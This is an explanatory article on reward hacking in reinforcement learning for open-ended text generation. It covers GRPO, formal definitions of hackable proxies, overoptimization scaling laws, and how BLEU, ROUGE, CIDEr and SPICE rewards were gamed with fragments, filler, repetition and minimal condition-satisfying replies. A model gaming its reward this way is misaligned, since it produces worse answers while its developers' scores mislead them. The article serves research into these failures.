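# Reward hacking and checkable proxy rewards in open-ended text generation

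## Why a task without a single right answer is hard to reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The method works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run it against tests. Much of what people ask of language models has no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended tasks (creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations) make up 56.4% of real use. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to a chatbot, which yielded 26,070 open-ended requests and 8,817 closed ones.

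Open-ended requests have no answer key, so designers need a substitute to train on them. No formula fully captures the quality they want in an answer, called the target quality. Training instead raises a proxy reward, which is a score that a computer can calculate. Reward hacking, or gaming, occurs when the proxy reward rises while target quality stalls or falls.

### The training loop

In each training step, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. These answers, called rollouts, differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probability. A reward function then gives each rollout a number, which is the policy's only signal in this process of what the designers want. An update changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts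 less probable, and the process repeats with new prompts.

Many of the runs in this field use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO converts the rewards of one prompt's rollouts into "advantages" by comparing them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one of four rollouts solves a mathematics problem, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on how much one update can change their probabilities. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second model, typically about as large as the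 policy, that learns to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

The basic version of GRPO computes a rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the reward. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a trivial difference in score can change the policy as much as a large one. Every token in a rollout also shares a single advantage, so a false sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest.

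Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts whose rollouts mostly agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. When one rollout in sixteen is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct rollout when eight are correct. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but that weakens the signal from hard prompts that only a few rollouts solve, which may be the most instructive.

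Training usually also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model that training started from. The penalty is this divergence times a coefficient, and it discourages text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The coefficient varies a good deal. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports using 0.001 with 16 rollouts for the reasoning model R1-Zero. That run also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift without tying it to its starting point. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't distinguish improvements from other changes.

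### When a program decides the reward

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program or an answer key decides the reward. The objective is still the score minus the KL penalty. In the R1-Zero run, the policy had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box so that a rule could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the policy's code against test cases. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

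The same company's developers used rules wherever they could, because rules are hard to manipulate, but used a learned reward model for requests such as creative writing, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A reward model is a language model with an added output that predicts how good an answer is. For R1, the developers trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers that another model had compared. They ran each comparison four times, with the answers in random order, and kept the chosen and rejected answers at similar lengths so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones. Even so, they used its scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because they had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

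### A notice about a water shut-off

Suppose a building manager asks a model to tell residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1 for pipe repairs, and that they should store some water on Monday. The designers have one good notice to compare the model's answer with. Such a text is called a reference answer, and other answers may be just as good.

- Reference: "Water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1 for pipe repairs. Please store some water on Monday."
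- Answer A: "We are fixing a pipe, so taps will be dry Tuesday 9 to 1. Fill jugs the night before."
- Answer B: "Water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1 for. Water on Monday. Pipe store. On."
- Answer C: "Water will be off on Monday from 9 to 1 for pipe repairs. Please store some water on Tuesday."
- Answer D: "Water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 1 for pipe repairs. Please store some water on Monday. Questions? Call 555-0142. Drink enough water every day. Keep stored water in clean, covered containers. Write the date on each container. Keep containers out of the sun. Boiling water removes lead from it. Check your taps for drips. Turn off the tap while you brush your teeth. Wash fruit before you eat it."

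Answer A is a good paraphrase. B is broken text. C reads well, but a resident who relies on it may find the water off on Tuesday. D is a correct notice with a phone number, followed by eight sentences of unrequested general advice, including the false claim that boiling removes lead.

**Many different answers are good.** Every correct solution to a mathematics problem has the same final value, so the key needs only one entry. A key for the notice would have to contain every good notice, including A, which uses none of the words "water," "off," "store" or "Monday." People also disagree about which good answer is better, and a single score per answer cannot represent that disagreement. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 independent human judgments on each of their examples and often found the annotators split between two responses. For responses that divided the annotators, scores from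 reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well, even though the responses were of comparable overall quality.

**Quality has several parts, and nobody can list every fault.** A notice should be accurate, readable, complete and short enough that people will read it. For medicine and science, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning quality. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request, where a good reply explains the risk, refuses, cites the relevant rule and offers a safer alternative. Checking one final item cannot cover all of that. A designer can score the parts separately, but only the parts they think of. Someone who has seen B and C might add a grammar check and a date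 check, and D would pass both. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as compression, because a reward reduces many features of an answer to one score and very different answers get the same score. Training can then move the policy toward whichever of those answers is easiest to produce.

**A notice's score has no independent check.** A mathematics problem has an answer key that exists before the policy writes anything and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the solution. A designer who doubts the score of a notice can only get another judgment, from a person or a stronger model. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models to score the policy but not to supply its reward, and they treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than as ground truth. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human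 graders agree with each other, which is reassuring but also limits what the panel can settle. A policy that only writes notices also lacks the kind of second measure that let the R1 developers show reward hacking, when they plotted the reward model's rising score against falling performance on Codeforces, a set of programming problems with tests.

### What "verifiable" means

These difficulties remain when a program computes the reward, because "verifiable" describes the check, not the quality that the check stands for. For example, a program can confirm that a notice contains the word "Tuesday," but C contains it too.

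*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request with the added condition that the response include exactly five numbers. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program checking the condition gave this full credit, but three judge models rated it 2.00 out of 10 on average, against 9.33 for the model's response to the same request without the condition. Across five model configurations, training on such checks raised satisfaction of the conditions from 26.98 to 44.93 on a 100-point scale, while a judge's rating of how well responses answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

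Mathematics has this problem too. Wang and colleagues point out that checking the final answer gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with an invented argument. The proxy is still much closer to the target in mathematics, since a correct answer is most of what the user wants.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Given a true reward and a set of possible policies, a proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising its average by switching policies within the set never lowers the average true reward.

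Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot can only clean a room fully or leave it alone, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because neglecting the kitchen loses at most the one point gained by cleaning another room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing it counts. This condition is hard to meet for a notice. If the proxy credits a phone number but ignores false advice, the harm from the advice can easily outweigh the value of the phone number.

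In their stricter main theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant, giving every policy the same score. Language models belong to this set because they sample their answers. An invented example shows how a proxy can fail even when it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a good, a mediocre and a bad notice have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and proxy scores of 10, 9 and 0. A policy that writes the good notice 65% of the time and the bad one otherwise averages 6.5 on both scales. A policy that always writes the mediocre notice averages 9 on the proxy but only 6 in true value. Training that moves from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy score and lowers quality.

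The theorem establishes that a harmful change exists, but training may not find it, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Reward hacking then means that optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy. For a language model, the natural base policy is the model before training on the proxy, so the practical question is whether that training made the model worse.

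### The rise and fall of true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gap between proxy reward and true quality grows during optimization. Learned reward models were then the usual way to train on open-ended tasks. Collecting enough human comparisons to track true quality was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score "gold." This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies while recording the gold score.

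The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two simple curves:

- for reinforcement learning, d × (α − β log d);
- for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one, d × (α − βd).

Both constants depend on the proxy, with α representing the initial benefit and β controlling the decline. In the best-of-n curve, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, after which the selected answers are worse than the starting policy's. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance,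 though the researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. Mahmoud and colleagues later found the same divergence when a weak judge applied a written list of criteria.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how much improvement a given amount of comparison data can support. In this model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Letting the policy move further than the data can support therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Results from experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons closely matched the predicted dependence on data. Additional comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. Taken at face value, the formula implies that doubling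 the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power.

Both studies could find the peak because they were designed to include a gold score. When training a model to write notices, a developer sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising after quality has peaked.

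## Scoring word overlap with a reference answer

The simplest proxy reward for a notice counts the words it shares with a reference answer. These scores, called overlap metrics, need only one reference answer per prompt and a short program. Researchers built the best-known ones, BLEU and ROUGE, to compare translation and summarization systems because human evaluation was slow, and only later used them as rewards. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation at one yearly summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours of work.

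### BLEU

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, started from precision, the share of a translation's words that also occur in a human translation. They then added two corrections, because plain precision is easy to game. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat," a translation that consists of "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count of each word at the number of times the word occurs in the reference, which lowers the precision to 2/7. The same rule applies to n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words:

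pₙ = matching n-grams after clipping ÷ n-grams in the answer

Precision also favors very short answers. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the two-word translation "of the," which scores 2/2 on single words and 1/1 on pairs although its references have at least 16 words. BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP) to prevent this. With a words in the answer and r words in the reference:

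- BP = 1 if a > r, and e^(1 − r/a) otherwise;
- BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

The penalty for "of the" is e^(−7), or about 0.001. Answers that are too long don't need a separate penalty, because each extra word that doesn't match the reference lowers the precision.

### ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L

ROUGE (recall-oriented understudy for gisting evaluation) is the equivalent for summaries. Lin defined its n-gram version as recall, meaning that the program divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference instead of the answer. Recall alone gives full marks to any text that contains the reference, however much else it contains. Researchers who train on ROUGE therefore usually use the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words. If m is the number of matching words after clipping, its F-score simplifies to:

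ROUGE-1 F = 2m ÷ (a + r)

ROUGE-L takes word order into account. It replaces m with the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L F = 2 × LCS ÷ (a + r)

Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman." The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5.

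### Scoring the water notice

The reference notice has 19 words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Answer A, the good paraphrase, also has 19 words and shares seven with the reference ("pipe," "will," "be," "Tuesday," "9," "to" and "1"), so its ROUGE-1 score is 14 ÷ 38, or 0.37. The broken Answer B has 17 words, and 16 of them match, so it scores 32 ÷ 36, or 0.89. Clipping excludes its third "on" because the reference has only two. Answer C, which swaps the two days, uses exactly the same words as the reference and scores 1.00. The longest common subsequences with the reference have 6 words for A, 14 for B and 17 for C.

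| Answer | ROUGE-1 F | ROUGE-L F | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| B: broken text | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| C: days swapped | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| D: correct notice plus unrequested advice | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The metrics correctly penalize D for adding 53 words that match nothing in the reference, whereas recall alone would have given it 1.00. But they lower D's score as much per word for the useful phone number as for the false claim about lead.

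Suppose A, B and C are the three rollouts in a GRPO group, with ROUGE-1 as the reward. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are about −1.39 for A, +0.50 for B and +0.90 for C. The update makes A, the good notice, less likely and both bad notices more likely. It most strongly reinforces C, which gives residents the wrong day. Switching to ROUGE-L lowers every score but hardly changes the advantages, which become −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93.

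Each error has its own cause in the formulas:

- A loses because a synonym counts as a miss. "Dry" earns nothing where the reference has "off." BLEU is harsher still, since A shares no run of four words with the reference and a single zero makes the whole product zero.
- B wins because the right words earn credit without forming sentences. Adding the fragment "Pipe store" to the rest of B raises its ROUGE-1 score from 0.82 to 0.89.
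- C wins because every word has the same weight. The days are the most important words in the notice, but swapping them costs at most two matches out of 19.

Lin also defined a more lenient ROUGE-L for texts of several sentences. It compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the answer and pools the words that match. C's first sentence lacks "Tuesday," but its second sentence contains it, so C now scores 1.00. B's score rises to 0.89.

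Adding a reference worded like A would give A a high score, because Lin's procedure scores an answer against each reference and takes the best result. B and C would keep their high scores, however, because adding a reference can never lower the maximum. Learned metrics, which compare texts using a neural network, can also give credit for synonyms.

### Ranking systems and rewarding single answers

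Papineni and colleagues warned that BLEU scores for individual sentences often differ from human judgments. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses most of its longer matches if every reference uses "economy of East Asia." They relied on such errors canceling out when BLEU compares whole systems over many sentences, with references from several translators. Reinforcement learning doesn't let the errors cancel out in this way, because each answer's own score affects whether that answer becomes more likely, and training favors answers that score higher than they should.

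In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured how well the metrics work on single answers, using human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.27 for ROUGE-L and 0.31 for BLEU with sequences of up to four words. The researchers counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39% of the summaries selected as good using ROUGE-1 met that standard. Böhm and colleagues note that ROUGE is fairly reliable for ranking systems by their average over many articles, so its success as an evaluation tool doesn't show that it will work as a reward.

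### Summaries trained on ROUGE

The training experiments below date from 2016 to 2022 and used models far smaller and less fluent than the recent language models that researchers have trained with BLEU rewards. Their effect sizes are therefore out of date, but the exploits are still instructive because they follow from the scoring formulas.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent neural network to summarize articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They began with supervised training, which raises the probability of each word in the reference summary, given the article and the reference words before it. They then switched to reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by random sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. The update made the sampled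 summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower one. The other summary's score served as the baseline, as the group's average score does in GRPO.

Human raters then scored summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. Five people rated each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 (out of 100) | Readability | Relevance |
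|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The network trained purely on the reward had the best ROUGE-1 score and the worst ratings. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button begins with two sound sentences taken almost word for word from the article, then breaks down into fragments, ending "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, and the summary from supervised training scored 41.58. Paulus and colleagues found that the most common readability problem was short, truncated sentences near the end.

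The F-score formula helps explain these endings. Each extra word adds 1 to the length of the answer, and also adds 1 to the matches if the reference contains it. The word therefore raises the score on average whenever its chance of matching is higher than m ÷ (a + r), which is half the current score. At a score of 0.40, any chance above 20% is enough. Words such as "in," "and" and "the" can often exceed that, whether or not they belong to a sentence. ROUGE-L also requires the new word to fit the order of the reference. A word added at the end can extend the common subsequence but never shorten it, so fragments can go there without losing existing matches.

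Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. The same arithmetic suggests a likely reason. ROUGE-2 scores were about 16 out of 100, so an additional pair needed an 8% chance of matching to be worth including. Pairs match less often than single words, so this low threshold is a plausible explanation for the length but not proof of the cause.

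### Combining the reward with supervised training

The remedy in the same study was to keep the supervised objective during reinforcement learning. The combined loss, which training lowers, is:

loss = γ × reinforcement loss + (1 − γ) × supervised loss

The supervised loss is the negative log-probability of the reference summary. Reference summaries rarely contain stray fragments, so this loss rises when the network makes fragments likely. The KL penalty in current training has a similar purpose, but it keeps the policy close to the starting model rather than to text that people wrote. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984, which gives the supervised loss a very small weight, but γ also serves to balance the two losses, which differ greatly in magnitude.

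The combination lost about half of the ROUGE-1 gain but restored readability to 7.04, slightly above the supervised network's score. It did not make the summaries accurate. For the article on Button, the combined network wrote that he was "his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain," which the article does not support.

A later experiment suggests that combining the losses doesn't guarantee readability either. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of combined loss with a different summarization network. Training with a ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, but readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10. Summaries tended to start reasonably and become meaningless as they went on. ROUGE-2, which wasn't rewarded, fell from 17.78 to 16.30. A developer without human raters could have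 taken that drop as a warning, although ROUGE-2 had risen slightly in Paulus and colleagues' pure-reward run.

In this experiment, Scialom and colleagues got better results by replacing part of the reward with two scores based on whether a question-answering model could answer questions about the article from the summary. When they fitted the reward's weights to human ratings, readability stayed almost unchanged at 6.96 and relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21.

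ROUGE's weakness also appears in best-of-n sampling, without any reinforcement learning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports results from sampling up to 2,048 summaries from a supervised 1.3-billion-parameter model and keeping the highest-scoring one. Human evaluators preferred summaries picked by reward models trained on human comparisons to those picked by ROUGE. As the number of samples grew, quality also appeared to decline much sooner under ROUGE. Selection doesn't change the model, so unstable training cannot explain this result.

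### Image captions trained on CIDEr and SPICE

Image captioning systems write short descriptions of pictures, which researchers compare with captions that people wrote. Two metrics designed for this task fix some faults of BLEU and ROUGE, but training exposed new faults in both metrics.

CIDEr gives words different weights. An n-gram that occurs in the captions of many images gets a low weight, and a rare one gets a high weight. The program turns each caption into a list of these weights and measures how closely the lists of the generated and reference captions align. A common variant, CIDEr-D, also clips repeated n-grams and multiplies the result by a length penalty:

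penalty = e^(−(difference in length)² ÷ (2 × 6²))

Such weights would help with C if days were rare in the training captions. They also let a policy add common words as filler with little effect on the score. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (Elhagry and Kadaoui, 2021) describes captions with endings such as "a little girl holding a cat in a of a." The metric penalizes captions that are too short, and the policy can use filler to reach the needed length. With the CIDEr-D penalty, for instance, a caption four words short of its reference keeps only 80% of its score, and four filler words remove that loss. The filler forms some odd word pairs, which can lower the score a little, but the gain from the added length can outweigh this.

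SPICE compares the content of captions rather than their word sequences. A parser converts each caption into a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and the score depends on how well the graphs match. "An off tap" and "a tap that is off" could count as the same content. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) found that training on SPICE alone produced long, repetitive captions. The caption for a picture of a fire truck included "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus." SPICE checks grammar only as far as its parser requires, and Elhagry and Kadaoui add that it allows duplicate entries in the graph. It therefore does not adequately penalize captions that repeat an object and its relations.

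Liu and colleagues distinguished two conditions that apply to every proxy reward. In their case, a metric should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. SPICE met the first condition but not the second. ROUGE fails both on the water notice, since A is good but scores low, while B and C are bad but score high. An evaluation of existing systems may reveal only the first failure, because those systems have not yet been trained to maximize the metric, which can lead to strange text with high scores.

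They responded with SPIDEr, an equally weighted sum of SPICE and CIDEr, so that CIDEr's matching of word sequences would penalize text that SPICE alone allows. They compared it with a weighted combination of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR (another overlap metric) and ROUGE. Training on that combination gave better results on all the standard metrics, but human raters found SPIDEr's captions acceptable four percentage points more often on a set of 492 images. Both methods beat supervised training, whose captions were rated acceptable 38% of the time. Captions written by people reached 87%, so changing the metric closed only a small part of the gap.

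Elhagry and Kadaoui describe a similar fix for the endings produced under CIDEr. The method adds SPICE to the CIDEr reward, because an ending such as "in a of a" can create a relation in SPICE's graph that matches nothing in the references. It also trains on the reference captions at the same time. Each metric penalizes a fault that the other misses, but the combination addresses only faults that the designers have already seen.

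CIDEr-D caused a different problem when reference captions were long. In *CIDEr-R*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) trained captioning models on Portuguese descriptions from Instagram, with one reference per image. These descriptions averaged 37.8 words and varied widely in length, while captions in COCO, the usual dataset, average 10.5 words and vary little. CIDEr-D's length penalty depends on the absolute difference in length, so a caption 20 words shorter than its reference keeps only 0.4% of its score. The models reached the required length by repeating words. One caption begins "foto aérea aérea aérea" ("aerial aerial aerial photo") and later repeats "casas casas" ("houses houses").

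CIDEr-R replaces the penalty with separate penalties for length and repetition. The length penalty divides the squared difference in length by the square of the reference's length, so a caption 20 words short of a 38-word reference keeps about 76% of its score. The repetition penalty lowers the score for each word that occurs more or less often than in the reference, and for each repeated word that the reference lacks. The repetition penalty has a weight of 0.8 and the length penalty 0.2. In dos Santos and colleagues' examples, the models then wrote shorter captions without the repetition.

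The evidence for CIDEr-R is narrower than for SPIDEr, because it consists of sample captions and automatic scores, without human ratings of the trained models' captions. When the researchers selected COCO images and kept one reference for each, training on CIDEr-R gave a higher SPICE score than training on CIDEr-D (23.5 against 22.7). On the full COCO dataset, which has several short references per image, CIDEr-D, whose length penalty was chosen for such data, did better (21.1 against 20.3).

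### Pretrained models and a better starting point

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, used a setup closer to current practice. They included a KL penalty in the reward and, for most tasks, used T5-base, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters. For each task, they trained separate policies on single metrics, including BLEU and several forms of ROUGE, and evaluated each policy on a wider set of metrics.

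The KL penalty helped only when the starting model could already do something like the task. In CommonGen, a model receives a few words and must write a sensible sentence that uses them all. T5-base did this poorly without supervised training, so the penalty kept the policy close to a model that wrote poor text, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Overlap metrics are likely to reward such copying, since the required words also occur in the reference sentences. Supervised training before reinforcement learning reduced the problem, because the penalty kept the policy close to a model that wrote usable sentences.

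Even with this better start, adding reinforcement learning to supervised training raised the automatic scores on CommonGen but not the human ratings. On news summarization, where the untuned model was already reasonably competent, it raised both. Ramamurthy and colleagues classed CommonGen as easy to hack and news summarization as not, although the pure ROUGE reward had failed on news summarization in 2017.

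## Overlap rewards with recent language models

ROUGE and CIDEr failed as rewards for small networks that already wrote poorly. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried BLEU as a reward for pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that it worked nearly as well as a learned reward model. Jiang and colleagues then used BLEU as a baseline in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, where it did worse than ordinary supervised training.

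### Agreement with human preferences

Chang and colleagues first tested BLEU without training anything. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and choose the better one. These prompts have no reference answers, so the researchers had other language models write them. They counted how often each method gave the higher score to the answer the user had chosen.

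| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model instead of 77.6%. BLEU is slightly behind either figure, and with 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points. Length alone accounts for a good part of the agreement above the 50% expected from guessing. But BLEU measures more than length, since its brevity penalty agreed less well with users without the n-gram counts.

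BLEU can also detect the requested format and correct facts, because an answer's shared phrases with the reference often include both when a strong model writes the reference. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score matched the reference's language headings and its figure of 6.1 billion.

Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72%, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, which is worse than picking the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, reached only 69.5%. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across reference models, agreement had a correlation of −0.78 with this difference in length. Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so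 many unmatched n-grams that the informative matches make little difference.

In a larger set of 18,219 examples, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. It may do poorly on mathematics because two equivalent expressions can share few symbols, and because the program that splits text into words may handle equations badly.

This test covers only the first of Liu and colleagues' two conditions, that good answers get high scores, because the models that wrote these answers had not been trained to raise BLEU.

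### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts with reference answers, mostly for writing tasks, from the Tulu 3 dataset. They had the untrained model answer each one and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest BLEU scores. They then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and BLEU as the reward. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the results on four sets of requests: MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B were:

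| Training | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 |
| GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 |

Chang and colleagues also trained models with a random reward as a control. Other researchers had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the reward was random, so a gain under BLEU might have come from the training procedure rather than from BLEU. Because GRPO rescales rewards, random rewards produce advantages as large as those from an informative reward. Yet random rewards gave the 7-billion-parameter model no meaningful gain and made the 3-billion-parameter model worse. Jiang and colleagues ran the same control on an instruction-tuned Llama model, and its average score fell from 40.9 to 12.7.

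Much of what the Qwen model learned from training with BLEU was probably basic, such as staying on topic. Before this training, when asked for headlines about bio-energy, it wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, partly in Korean. Such an answer would score low against almost any reference about bio-energy. Results from smaller runs with 1,000 prompts each also fit this explanation. Training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU gave an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for those with the highest initial BLEU.

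The source of the references had a less consistent effect in training than in the agreement test. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, the dataset's own references gave the best average. Across the full pool, people wrote 45.2% of the dataset's references.

| Source of references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 dataset | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
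| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training with Gemini's references barely changed the model's score. These references averaged 670 tokens, but training cut the policy's answers off at 512, so the brevity penalty may have favored answers that reached the limit. Using five references worked better than using any single synthetic source, but did not beat the single Tulu 3 reference. Across five sources, the correlation between a source's agreement with users and the trained model's score was 0.34, which is too weak to use for choosing references.

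### Human ratings and factual accuracy

In Chang and colleagues' study, two coauthors also compared 120 pairs of answers, one from the model trained on BLEU and one from the model trained on the reward model, without knowing which was which. One annotator rated the BLEU model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The result is compatible with rough parity, but the sample is small and the annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 where both had a clear preference (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

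The BLEU model also did well on factual accuracy. Chang and colleagues measured this with VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. The score combines the share of supported claims with a measure of whether the answer contains enough of them.

| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
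| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

VeriScore doesn't measure whether an answer responds to the question. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU model gave a wrong birth date and no age. VeriScore still counted most of the 19 claims in its answer as supported, including that the person had lived through both world wars. However, the BLEU model had a higher share of supported claims than either other model on all three sets, so making more claims cannot explain its whole advantage.

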